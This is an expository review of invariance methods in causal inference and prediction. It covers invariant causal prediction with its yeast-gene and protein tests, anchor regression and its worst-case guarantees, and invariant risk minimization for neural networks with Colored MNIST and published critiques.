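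Without the requirement that $a$ differ from the mean, ICP can miss direct causes. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = -X_1 + \eta$, where $X_1$ and $\eta$ have the same distribution with mean zero. With no intervention, $X_1$ cancels out and $Y = \eta + \varepsilon$. Fixing $X_1$ at 0 doesn't change this, and fixing $X_2$ at 0 gives $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$. The distribution of $Y$ is the same in all three environments, so the empty set passes and ICP finds neither cause.

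Far fewer experiments can be enough. If all the other direct causes directly influence one of them, intervening on that one alone identifies the whole set, except for coincidental values of the coefficients. In the toxin example, exposure is the only direct cause. If the second environment differs only in the variance of exposure, two sets pass, exposure alone and exposure with the reading, and their intersection is exposure. If it differs only in the laboratory's precision, the severity of the disease has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. Changing an effect of the target can rule that effect out as a cause, but it doesn't reveal the causes.

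Peter Thwaites asked how likely it is that unknown interventions belong to the listed types. The authors replied that the guarantee against false causes holds for any type of intervention that leaves the target's equation unchanged. This reply addresses the risk of errors, but Thwaites was asking how often the method would find any causes.

### Neither faithfulness nor a record of the interventions

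Many older methods of causal discovery assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. The cancellation in the last example violates this assumption, since $X_1$ causes $Y$ but is independent of it. Joris Mooij, commenting on Peters and colleagues, explained why ICP does not need faithfulness. Given its direct causes, $Y$ is independent of the environment whether or not faithfulness holds. A coincidental cancellation can only let additional sets pass, which can only shrink the intersection. Mooij considered this potentially a huge advantage, because real data probably violate faithfulness.

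A researcher does not need to know which variables an intervention targeted. The proof requires only that each case be labeled by environment and that $Y$'s equation be the same in every environment. A biologist can even merge a thousand different experiments into one environment and the guarantee still holds, though merging averages away some of the differences that identify causes.

In exchange, as Mooij also noted, ICP has to assume that there are no hidden confounders, and real data probably violate this assumption too. Suppose that the environment changes $X_1$, that $X_1$ causes $X_2$, that $X_2$ causes $Y$, and that a hidden variable influences both $X_2$ and $Y$. The direct cause $X_2$ fails the test on its own. The sets $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ pass, so ICP outputs $X_1$, an indirect cause. The ICP paper proves that with hidden variables, and now assuming faithfulness, the output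 still contains only direct or indirect causes. For someone choosing which gene to delete, an indirect cause may serve just as well. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* explains that intervening on one variable after another and recording what changes yields all the causes, direct and indirect, and that ICP narrows them down to the direct ones.

Selective recording is more dangerous because it can lead ICP to identify $X$ as a cause of $Y$ when it is not one. Linbo Wang, Shizhe Chen and Ali Shojaie described data in which whether a case enters the sample depends on both $X$ and $Y$, as when a hospital admits people for either of two conditions. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, who proposed ICP, conceded the point.

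### Simulations

Peters and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where the true causes are known. They drew 100 random settings and generated 1,000 data sets in each. The systems were linear with Gaussian noise and had 5 to 40 variables. Each data set had 100 to 500 cases from an undisturbed environment and the same number from a disturbed one. They then used each method to estimate the direct causes of a randomly chosen variable.

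ICP named a false cause in at most about 5% of the data sets, as the theorem guarantees, and often in fewer. Every other method reached error rates of 40% or more. But LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causes from non-Gaussian noise, was best at recovering the exact set of direct causes in 54 of the 100 settings, while ICP was best in 23. A search over causal graphs that used information about which variables had been disturbed (GIES) was best in 14, and a similar search without that information (GES) in 3.

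LiNGAM's success is surprising because the noise in each environment was Gaussian. Pooling two environments with different variances produces a non-Gaussian mixture, which LiNGAM can exploit, although no theorem covers its use on such data. I think a fair comparison must consider the consequences of an error. A laboratory that can check a candidate in an afternoon might prefer the method that is more often exactly right, while one that needs a year per candidate might prefer ICP.

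### Yeast genes

The main test on real data uses measurements that Patrick Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014. They recorded the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 deletion strains, each lacking one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, and took each gene in turn as the target. They split the deletion strains into three blocks and predicted the effect of each deletion without using the block that contained it.

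Because there were so many genes, they simplified the procedure. They used boosting, a standard regression technique, to choose ten candidate causes per target, tested sets of at most three, and kept only results with a single cause. They also kept a target only if at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet that standard, so random guesses would succeed at that rate.

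ICP produced eight predictions that the authors could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would do as well about once in 70,000 tries. The eight top-ranked pairs of each rival method contained one or two correct ones. The authors also report what happened when they changed the details:

| Candidates chosen by | Test | Required p-value of best set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosting | residuals | 0.1 | 6 of 8 |
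| lasso | residuals | 0.1 | 5 of 8 |
| boosting | residuals | 0.01 | 9 of 21 |
| lasso | residuals | 0.01 | 8 of 17 |
| boosting | coefficients | 0.1 | 3 of 4 |
| lasso | coefficients | 0.1 | 1 of 1 |
| boosting | coefficients | 0.01 | 6 of 7 |
| lasso | coefficients | 0.01 | 3 of 4 |

Every variant beats chance by a wide margin. But the significance level was set so that, if the model were right, there would be a 95% chance of no false cause anywhere in the data. The main analysis has two apparent errors, and the variant with 21 predictions has twelve. Some of these may be real effects too small to count under the 1% rule. Others probably reflect hidden variables, nonlinear relations or deletions that disturbed more than one gene, all of which the paper lists. On data like these, the 95% is better read as what would hold if the model were right than as the reliability to expect in practice.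 The check also can't tell direct from indirect causes, because deleting a gene shows its total effect.

Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, repeated the exercise with a stricter standard, requiring the activity of both genes to fall outside the range of all the other samples, which happens for about 0.1% of pairs. They ranked the pairs by how often ICP selected them in random subsamples of the data. The top four all met the standard, as did seven of the top 20, whereas 25 random guesses would yield 0.03 successes on average.

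A list of known interactions between yeast genes gave less support. It contained four of the top 20 pairs, and only one of those four was among the seven successes. Judging by the gene names, which number yeast genes by their position along the chromosome, four of the seven successful pairs, including the top one, are neighbours or near neighbours. Deleting a gene can physically disturb the one beside it, so some of these effects may be real without showing how yeast regulates its genes.

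### Protein signalling

Qingyuan Zhao, Charles Zheng, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani reported a less favourable result in their comment on Peters and colleagues. They ran the Peters group's software on measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, which Karen Sachs and colleagues had published in 2005. Biologists know many of the links between these proteins, and Sachs's method had recovered 15 of them and missed three.

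For nine of the 11 proteins, ICP rejected every set and returned no causes. For the other two, it returned three causes, one of which matched a known link. Zhao and colleagues blamed the restriction to linear relations.

The paper attributes this to the interventions. The reagents in some environments may act on the target protein itself, in which case no set is invariant across all the environments. The paper therefore runs ICP on every pair of environments, corrects for the number of pairs, and combines the discoveries. A pair in which the target was disturbed will usually contribute nothing, but the other pairs can still reveal causes. The paper reports reasonable agreement with the network Sachs had proposed.

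The reply is only partly convincing. Zhao and colleagues had already left out the environments with a known intervention on the target, so the explanation holds only if some reagents had unrecorded effects. That is plausible in a cell, but nobody has shown it here. Bühlmann presents the pairwise results as an illustration and says there is "no real ground-truth available". In his comment, Hansen identifies the underlying weakness, which is that a single environment that violates the assumption can leave the method with no answer, even if some model is very nearly invariant. He asked for a version that would find such a model.

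### Nonlinear relations, hidden causes and time

The guarantee also holds for nonlinear relations, because its proof requires only a valid test. If the noise is added to a smooth function of the predictors, a researcher can fit that function to the pooled data and compare the residuals, as in the second test. Without the assumption of additive noise, the test has to detect any difference between two conditional distributions. Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens warned that such general tests may have much less power in small samples, so that ICP would miss more causes.

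Ordinary ICP can miss direct causes when other causes are hidden. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) starts from the equation $Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon$, where $H$ is unobserved and its mean differs between environments. The set $\{X_1\}$ then fails the invariance test, although $X_1$ is a direct cause, and ICP often returns nothing. One could instead test for invariance given both $X_1$ and a hidden variable, but only with restrictions on that variable. Without them every set passes, because one can always invent a hidden variable that takes a different value for each observation.

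Christiansen and Peters solve this by letting the hidden variable $H$ take only a few values. With two values, the data in each environment are a mixture of two regressions. The two sets of coefficients must be the same in every environment, but the mixture proportions may change. They derive a test for this invariance and prove that it limits false discoveries in large samples. Their method also handles time series in which the hidden state at one moment depends on the state before it. They applied it to photosynthesis, with vegetation type as the hidden state.

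For time-ordered data, Bühlmann suggests searching for the division into periods that yields the most discoveries. A poor division would reduce the test's power without leading to false discoveries, as long as the researcher corrects for the search.

### Later tests on gene data

Methods that build on ICP are still usually tested on yeast data. The Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues considers all 6,170 genes without preselecting any. On held-out deletions it achieved high precision and moderate recall, and outperformed invariance methods that depend on preselection. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) compares methods on ten target genes. For some targets, its own method finds no cause where Wu and colleagues' method does, and for others it adds a few genes to ICP's list.

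Perturb-seq, a technique that disturbs genes in individual cells and measures the activity of many other genes in each cell, now provides much larger datasets. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites several studies of this kind that assume, as ICP does, that a disturbance leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. But most of the new methods try to map the whole network at once instead of finding the causes of one target. *PACER* (2026) does this with data from two human cell lines, and *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) does it for 521 genes. The 2025 paper compares its method with GIES and LiNGAM, among others, but not with ICP, so it doesn't show whether ICP's caution would help at this scale as it did in yeast.

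## Invariance as protection against changed conditions

ICP is a method for finding causes, but it often finds none, and a hospital that has to predict how next year's patients will fare still needs a model. Bühlmann argues in his lecture that invariance is useful there too, because a relation that has held under many disturbances should predict better under new ones, even if no one can defend it as causal. He calls this a "diluted form of causality", a phrase he credits to the statistician Ed George.

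The argument uses worst-case risk, which is a model's highest expected error over a stated class of environments. Its conclusion therefore depends on which environments are in the class.

### Why causal coefficients are the cautious choice

Bühlmann writes the modeller's aim as

$$\arg\min_b \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e - X^e b)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the environments in which someone may have to predict. If $\mathcal{F}$ includes every intervention on the predictors, however strong, and none that touches the target's own equation, the solution is the vector of causal coefficients.

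To see why, write the target's equation as $Y = X^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, with zeros in $\beta$ for predictors that are not direct causes. Suppose that an intervention sets all the predictors to values $x$ chosen from outside. A modeller who predicts with coefficients $b$ then has the expected squared error

$$\big(x^\top(\beta - b)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

If $b \neq \beta$, some choice of $x$ makes the first term arbitrarily large, so the worst-case risk is infinite. With $b = \beta$, the error is $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ in every environment.

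In the toxin example, a rule that gives exposure the weight $b_1$ and the laboratory reading the weight $b_2$ has the error

$$s\,(1 - b_1 - b_2)^2 + (1 - b_2)^2 + v\,b_2^2,$$

where $s$ is the variance of exposure and $v$ that of the laboratory's noise. If both can grow without limit, only $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$ keep the error bounded.

Bühlmann likes this result because it turns a question about causes into one about prediction, with no search for a causal graph. But it requires disturbances of unlimited strength and an untouched target, and neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, object mainly to the first. They point out that disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large, and that a model built to withstand any disturbance predicts worse than least squares on ordinary data.

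### Predicting from an invariant set

A modeller can get a similar guarantee without identifying any causes. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume only that some set of predictors $S^*$ has the same relation to the target in all the training environments and in the new one. They regress the target on $S^*$ alone, using the pooled data, and prove that no other rule has a lower worst-case risk over the environments that share this relation.

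In the linear case, the reason is that the rule's error is $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ in every such environment. In one of those environments, the remaining predictors are noise unrelated to anything else, so no rule can have an error below $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ there.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that no one can use training data to test whether the assumption holds in the new environment. They doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about unseen environments without a similar assumption.

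Someone who wants predictions also uses invariant sets differently from someone who wants causes. ICP keeps only the variables common to all the sets that pass, whereas a forecaster wants the most accurate of those sets. If only exposure varied between the towns and the laboratory's noise always had variance 1, exposure and the reading together would pass with an error of 0.5, half that of exposure alone, and it would be silly to drop the reading because it is an effect. (*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, a 2021 paper on worst-case prediction, warns that the full set of stable predictors is not always the best one either.)

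Niklas Pfister and colleagues introduced stabilised regression in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019). The method averages the regressions on all the sets of predictors that pass tests of both stability and accuracy, rather than relying on a single set. In large samples it should give the most weight to the "stable blanket". A target's ordinary Markov blanket is the smallest set of predictors such that, once these are known, the others add no information about the target. The stable blanket is defined the same way, but after excluding the effects of the target that the environment disturbs and anything those effects influence. In the toxin example, both predictors are in the Markov blanket but only exposure is in the stable blanket. Pfister and colleagues also run a version that selects on accuracy alone. A variable that ranks high in that version and low in the stable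 one is probably a useful predictor whose relation to the target changes, which a biologist may want to know.

So far the argument for invariance rests on the worst case, which may never happen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also give an example in which the invariant rule does better on average. One predictor is an effect of the target, $Z = cY + \eta$, and each environment has its own randomly drawn coefficient $c$. The invariant rule has a smaller average error in new environments than the pooled regression if the coefficients have mean zero, or if they have a nonzero mean but vary enough.

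The mean-zero case favours invariance. There, a laboratory's readings are as likely to fall as to rise with severity, so any pattern in them that affects the pooled fit is due to chance in which environments were in the training data. The toxin example is less favourable. The pooled fit's error there is $(25 + 4v)/49$, which is linear in $v$, so its average over many laboratories depends only on the average $v$. Pooling has the lower average error whenever the average $v$ is below 6, however widely the laboratories differ.

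### What the protection costs

The same example also gives a price for strict invariance. The pooled fit and exposure alone, whose error is always 1, are not the only two options. Suppose the modeller knows that $v$ will never exceed some limit $V$. Setting $b_1 = 1 - b_2$ removes any dependence on how much exposure varies and leaves the error $(1 - b_2)^2 + v\,b_2^2$. This is largest at $v = V$, and the value of $b_2$ that makes that largest error as small as possible is $1/(1 + V)$. The worst-case risk is then

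$$\frac{V^2}{(1+V)^2} + \frac{V}{(1+V)^2} = \frac{V}{1+V}.$$

| Limit V | Best weight on the reading | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of pooled fit | Error of exposure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 8.59 | 1 |

Since $V/(1+V)$ is always below 1, dropping the reading is optimal only if there is no limit on the noise variance. The pooled fit, with its weight of 2/7, is the best worst-case choice for $V = 2.5$, the average of the two training variances. Ordinary least squares therefore provides some protection, but only against laboratories about as noisy as the ones it was fitted on.

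Guessing the limit slightly wrong does little harm. A modeller who plans for a variance of $V$ still does better than one who uses exposure alone until the true variance exceeds $2V + 1$. If $V$ is 4, for example, that threshold is 9.

The last row can be used to argue for or against strict invariance. If laboratories may be as bad as $v = 99$, strict invariance gives up only 1% of worst-case accuracy and avoids the need to estimate a limit, while the pooled fit has a very large error. But if the next laboratory is good, with $v = 1$, the cautious model has an error of 0.98 and exposure alone has 1, against 0.59 for the pooled fit. Worst-case risk does not depend on how often the worst case occurs, so a hospital that mostly meets good laboratories could reasonably reject it as a criterion.

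### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed a method for the ground between these extremes. They call the variable that distinguishes the environments an anchor, written $A$. It can be a hospital label, an experimental batch, a period or a numerical quantity, as long as nothing else in the system influences it. Their model is linear,

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA,$$

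where $H$ stands for hidden variables, $B$ holds the coefficients of the structural equations, and $M$ gives the amount by which the anchor shifts each variable. Unlike the environment in ICP, the anchor may act directly on the target, and on hidden confounders as well.

Write $r = Y - X^\top b$ for the prediction error and $P_A r$ for the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can explain. If the anchor is a hospital label, $P_A r$ is just the mean error in each hospital. Anchor regression chooses

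$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The first term is the scatter of the errors within hospitals, and the second is large if the model predicts systematically too high in some hospitals and too low in others. At $\gamma = 1$ the two add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ differences between hospitals are not penalized, which amounts to adjusting for the hospital.

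As $\gamma$ grows, the errors have to become uncorrelated with the anchor. This is the principle of instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate causal effects despite a hidden confounder. An instrument influences the target only through the predictors and is unrelated to the confounder. If there are enough instruments, only the causal coefficients leave errors uncorrelated with all of them. For $\gamma$ between 1 and infinity, anchor regression interpolates between least squares and this causal estimate.

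Anchor regression is easy to compute. The modeller takes the part of each variable that the anchor explains, multiplies it by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed that the estimates coincide with those from the "k-class" estimators, which econometricians proposed in the 1950s to improve on instrumental variables in finite samples.

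The main theorem explains what $\gamma$ means. Because the system is linear, the error of any $b$ is a weighted sum $r = w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$, where $v$ is the shift the environment applies and the weights $w$ depend on $b$. In the training data $v = MA$, so the anchor explains the part $w^\top MA$ and leaves $w^\top\varepsilon$. In a new environment with a fixed shift $v$, the expected squared error is

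$$\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2.$$

Now let $C^\gamma$ be the class of shifts for which $(w^\top v)^2 \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[(w^\top MA)^2]$ whatever the weights. Some shift in the class attains this bound, and therefore

$$\sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^\top b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

Anchor regression minimises the right-hand side, so it has the lowest possible worst-case risk over shifts in the directions already present in the data, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times their typical size. Choosing $\gamma = 4$, for example, protects against shifts up to twice the typical size. The method does not protect against shifts in new directions.

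Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a system in which $A$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and

$$X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1. The objective is $(3-b)^2 + (1+\gamma)(1-b)^2 + 1$, so the best slope is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The table gives the expected squared error when a new environment shifts $X$ by a fixed amount.

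| Method | γ | Slope | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjusting for A | 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| instrumental variables | ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Only the causal slope has the same error under every shift, but it is the worst choice when nothing shifts. With $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers shifts of up to $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, and the model in fact has lower error than the causal one for shifts of up to about 3.5.

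Bühlmann reports the same trade-off in simulations with 300 training cases and 2,000 test cases. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 7$ predicted substantially better than least squares when he multiplied the anchors in the test data by $\sqrt{10}$, but slightly worse when the test data resembled the training data.

He also extends the method to nonlinear models by combining the same objective with boosting. This usually reduced the errors, but in one simulation with strong shifts, the median error of a random forest roughly doubled, because forests cannot extrapolate beyond the values they were fitted on. Fitting a straight line first and then a forest to the residuals solved the problem, and the anchor objective cut the median error of that combination by 83%.

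### A stable coefficient that is not the causal one

Against some disturbances, even very strong ones, the causal coefficients are a poor choice. Take the last system again, but let the anchor act on the hidden variable instead of on $X$:

$$H \leftarrow A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X \leftarrow H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The causal effect of $X$ is still 1. If a new environment shifts $H$ by $t$, a rule with slope $b$ has error $(3-b)^2(1+t^2) + (1-b)^2 + 1$. For the causal slope this is $5 + 4t^2$, which grows without limit as the shift grows. Anchor regression with very large $\gamma$ gives a slope of 3, and its error is 5 for every $t$ because $Y - 3X = \varepsilon_Y - 2\varepsilon_X$ does not contain $H$. This slope is three times the causal effect because it uses $X$ both as a cause of $Y$ and as a measurement of the hidden variable $H$. Rothenhäusler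 and colleagues report the same pattern in a similar example, where least squares, anchor regression and adjusting for the anchor all have lower error than the causal coefficient at every size of shift.

Bühlmann defines the diluted causes of a target as the variables whose coefficients stay nonzero as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, and describes them as the "key drivers" that explain the target stably under many strong shifts. In practice, they should replicate across studies. The limiting coefficients are provably the same in two studies if the anchors shift the variables in the same directions (by whatever amounts), the noise has the same covariances up to a common factor, and some choice of coefficients leaves the errors uncorrelated with the anchors.

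Still, "causality" is too strong a word. A slope of 3 is a good basis for predicting $Y$ however $H$ shifts, but raising $X$ by one unit would not raise $Y$ by anything close to three. "Shift-invariant" would describe the property without implying that it would. Bühlmann himself says that what he has is "a certain shift invariance", and that invariance does not capture every notion of causality.

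Anchor regression does support a causal reading in one case, when the solutions for $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ agree. All the solutions in between then agree too. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients are then total causal effects and that no hidden variable confounds them, provided that an anchor acts on every predictor, the causal graph has no loops and no effects cancel by coincidence. The two solutions differ in both systems above, with slopes of 2 and 1 in the first and 2 and 3 in the second.

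### The exchange in *Statistical Science*

*Statistical Science* published Bühlmann's lecture in August 2020 with comments by Vanessa Didelez and Stefan Wager and a reply by Bühlmann. Both commentators were friendly, but each identified a point where the argument requires more information than a label for each environment.

Didelez asked how an analyst should treat the anchor. One can adjust for it ($\gamma = 0$), ignore it ($\gamma = 1$) or use it as an instrument ($\gamma = \infty$), and the right choice depends on what the anchor does. If it is an instrument, or nearly one, adjusting for it can worsen the bias from a hidden confounder (bias amplification). In the table for the first system, for example, the causal slope is 1, ignoring the anchor gives 1.67, and adjusting for it gives 2. Adjustment removes the variation in $X$ that comes from the anchor, which is unrelated to the confounder,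 so the confounder accounts for more of what remains.

Bühlmann (2020), in *Rejoinder*, agreed, and conceded that he had "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for choosing $\gamma$. He offered two working rules. If the rest of the system does not influence the anchor, $\gamma$ should reflect the expected strength of future disturbances relative to those in the data. Otherwise, one can leave out each environment in turn and choose the $\gamma$ with the lowest worst-case error on the environments left out. He noted that the second rule assumes the new environment lies within the range of the old ones. This assumption makes the rule much less appealing, since the theorem is most valuable for shifts larger than any on record. A third way is to choose the $\gamma$ that minimises a quantile of the expected squared error across the anchor's values. If all the variables are Gaussian and there is a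 single anchor, $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile. That percentile also describes the variation already in the data.

Bühlmann also defended intermediate values of $\gamma$ for analysts who want the causal effect. Even with valid instruments, the usual instrumental-variables estimate can have a very large or infinite variance. A large but finite $\gamma$ reduces the variance but adds a bias that is typically slight.

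Didelez's other point was that the kind of intervention matters. Anchor regression deals with shifts, which move a variable but leave it connected to its causes, and not with interventions that set a variable's value and cut those connections. The toxin example shows how much can depend on the kind of change. Exposure and the readings vary by different amounts in the two towns, but every variable has mean zero in both. The mean error in each town is therefore zero for any coefficients, so the penalty vanishes and anchor regression with the town as anchor gives the pooled fit for every $\gamma$. If instead one town's laboratory read one unit too high and the other's one unit too low, with the same noise variance $v$ in both, the weight on the reading would be $1/(1 + v + \gamma)$. This weight would fall towards zero as $\gamma$ grew, just as it does when a modeller plans for ever noisier laboratories.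 With enough data, ICP would detect either difference between the towns.

Wager approached the subject from the potential-outcomes tradition, in which researchers compare what would happen to the same person with and without a treatment. In Bühlmann's summary of Wager's comment, researchers in that tradition seek a well-defined average effect for the people in a study, under minimal assumptions, while those who use invariance seek results that carry over to other people. Wager's example was GAIN, a Californian programme begun in 1986 to move welfare recipients into work. Its average effect differed from county to county, but the effects appeared stable once he compared people with similar characteristics.

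The counties had enrolled different mixes of welfare recipients. According to *Approximate Residual Balancing* (2016), which uses the same data, Riverside and San Diego tried to register everyone on welfare, while Alameda and Los Angeles concentrated on long-term recipients. This difference can produce unequal average effects. Suppose such a programme raises yearly earnings by $500 for long-term recipients and by $1,500 for everyone else. The average effect would be $600 in a county where 90% of participants are long-term recipients and $1,000 in one where half are, even though the programme works the same way in both.

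Bühlmann accepted the example and acknowledged that his lecture had not brought out this kind of invariance. He sketched a version of the anchor model with separate functions of a person's characteristics for treated and untreated people, using the anchors to stabilise both. This kind of invariance is weaker than the kind in his lecture. A county's labour market may raise or lower everyone's earnings, so that no set of predictors has a stable relation to earnings, while the programme's effect on people of a given kind stays the same. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023) develops this case and argues that a stable effect may be enough for someone who only has to decide whom to treat.

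## Invariance as a training objective for neural networks

ICP and anchor regression start from named, measured variables, such as genes or laboratory readings. A photograph has only pixels, and the same pixel can show grass in one picture and a cow's ear in the next, so selecting a subset of pixels does not separate the animal from its background. Searching over subsets would also be infeasible, since even a 14 × 14 image with two colour channels has 392 variables and therefore 2³⁹² subsets to test. Text has a similar problem, because what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

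Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the variables too. They argue that causal relations hold between the things a camera captures, not between pixels, so a method has to recover something closer to those things before it can look for stable relations.

### From a constraint to a penalty

They divide a network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

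$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary ERM. The constraint means that refitting the classifier in any single environment would not improve its performance there. Features that encode the background violate the constraint, because a classifier fitted where 90% of cows stand on grass gives more weight to green than one fitted where 80% do.

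To turn the constraint into a penalty, one might measure the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment. This works badly. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $X_2$ is the unstable variable. As $c$ shrinks, least squares compensates with an ever larger coefficient on the second feature, so the distance grows without limit just before the correct answer, $c = 0$. Arjovsky and colleagues use the gradient of the risk instead, which changes smoothly. They also notice that doubling the features and halving $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so they fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself. The practical version, IRMv1, is

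$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

The second term measures how fast the risk in each environment would change if someone multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1. For squared error, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$.

In the toxin example, the pooled fit would be more accurate if its predictions were about 10% larger in the first town and about 3% smaller in the second, so it is penalized in both. Only two linear rules have zero penalty in both towns: the one that uses exposure alone, with coefficient 1, and the one that always predicts 0. The zero rule predicts much less accurately, so the first term of the objective rules it out.

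Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems whose inputs mix stable and unstable features. If there are $d$ inputs and the representation keeps $r$ dimensions, invariance across more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all environments. With 20 inputs and 10 dimensions, this requires at least 13 training environments. Their simulations had 20 inputs and only three environments, yet IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM or ICP. They tried but failed to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations.

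### Colored MNIST

The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the MNIST digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but the researchers flip a random quarter of the labels. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

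Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that recognises every digit matches the label only 75% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the training data and 10% on the test data. The table gives the accuracies of the trained networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
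| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant classifier | 75 | 75 |

IRM recovers most of the accuracy that ERM loses in the test environment. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in that environment, while choosing ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues reran the comparison with random settings and squared error, IRM still clearly beat ERM. But a real user could only select a model using the training data, and the model with the lowest IRM objective on that data did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting 0.

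### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how IRM behaves with fewer environments than a guarantee requires. In their model, each label $y$ is 1 or −1 and comes with two kinds of Gaussian features. Given the label, the mean of the invariant features is the same in every environment, while the mean of the environmental features varies. The network's input is a mixture of the two. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the environments outnumber the environmental features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest risk uses environmental features.

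For example, suppose two environmental features have noise of variance 1. Their means are $2y$ and 0 in the first environment, and 0 and $2y$ in the second. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both environments. Suppose there is also an invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1. This feature alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, but with the sum it classifies 96% correctly, and IRM selects the combination. In a new environment where the environmental means are $-2y$ and 0, the same classifier is right only 28% of the time. A third training environment with means $y$ and 0 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there would be $y$ instead of $2y$.

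No other test of invariance on those two environments would have detected it either, because the pair has exactly the same joint distribution with the label in both. ICP only selects from the features it is given, so it would never have formed the sum of the two environmental features. Being able to build new features makes IRM usable on images, but it also creates more chances for accidental agreement between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than available environments.

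For the nonlinear case, they draw a ball around the average of each training environment's environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of its cases. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features, with ERM's weights, outside them. With 100 environmental features and a suitable radius, at most about four training cases in a million fall outside, so the IRM penalty is tiny. But nearly all cases from a sufficiently different new environment fall outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough in that environment, the predictor is wrong on nearly every case.

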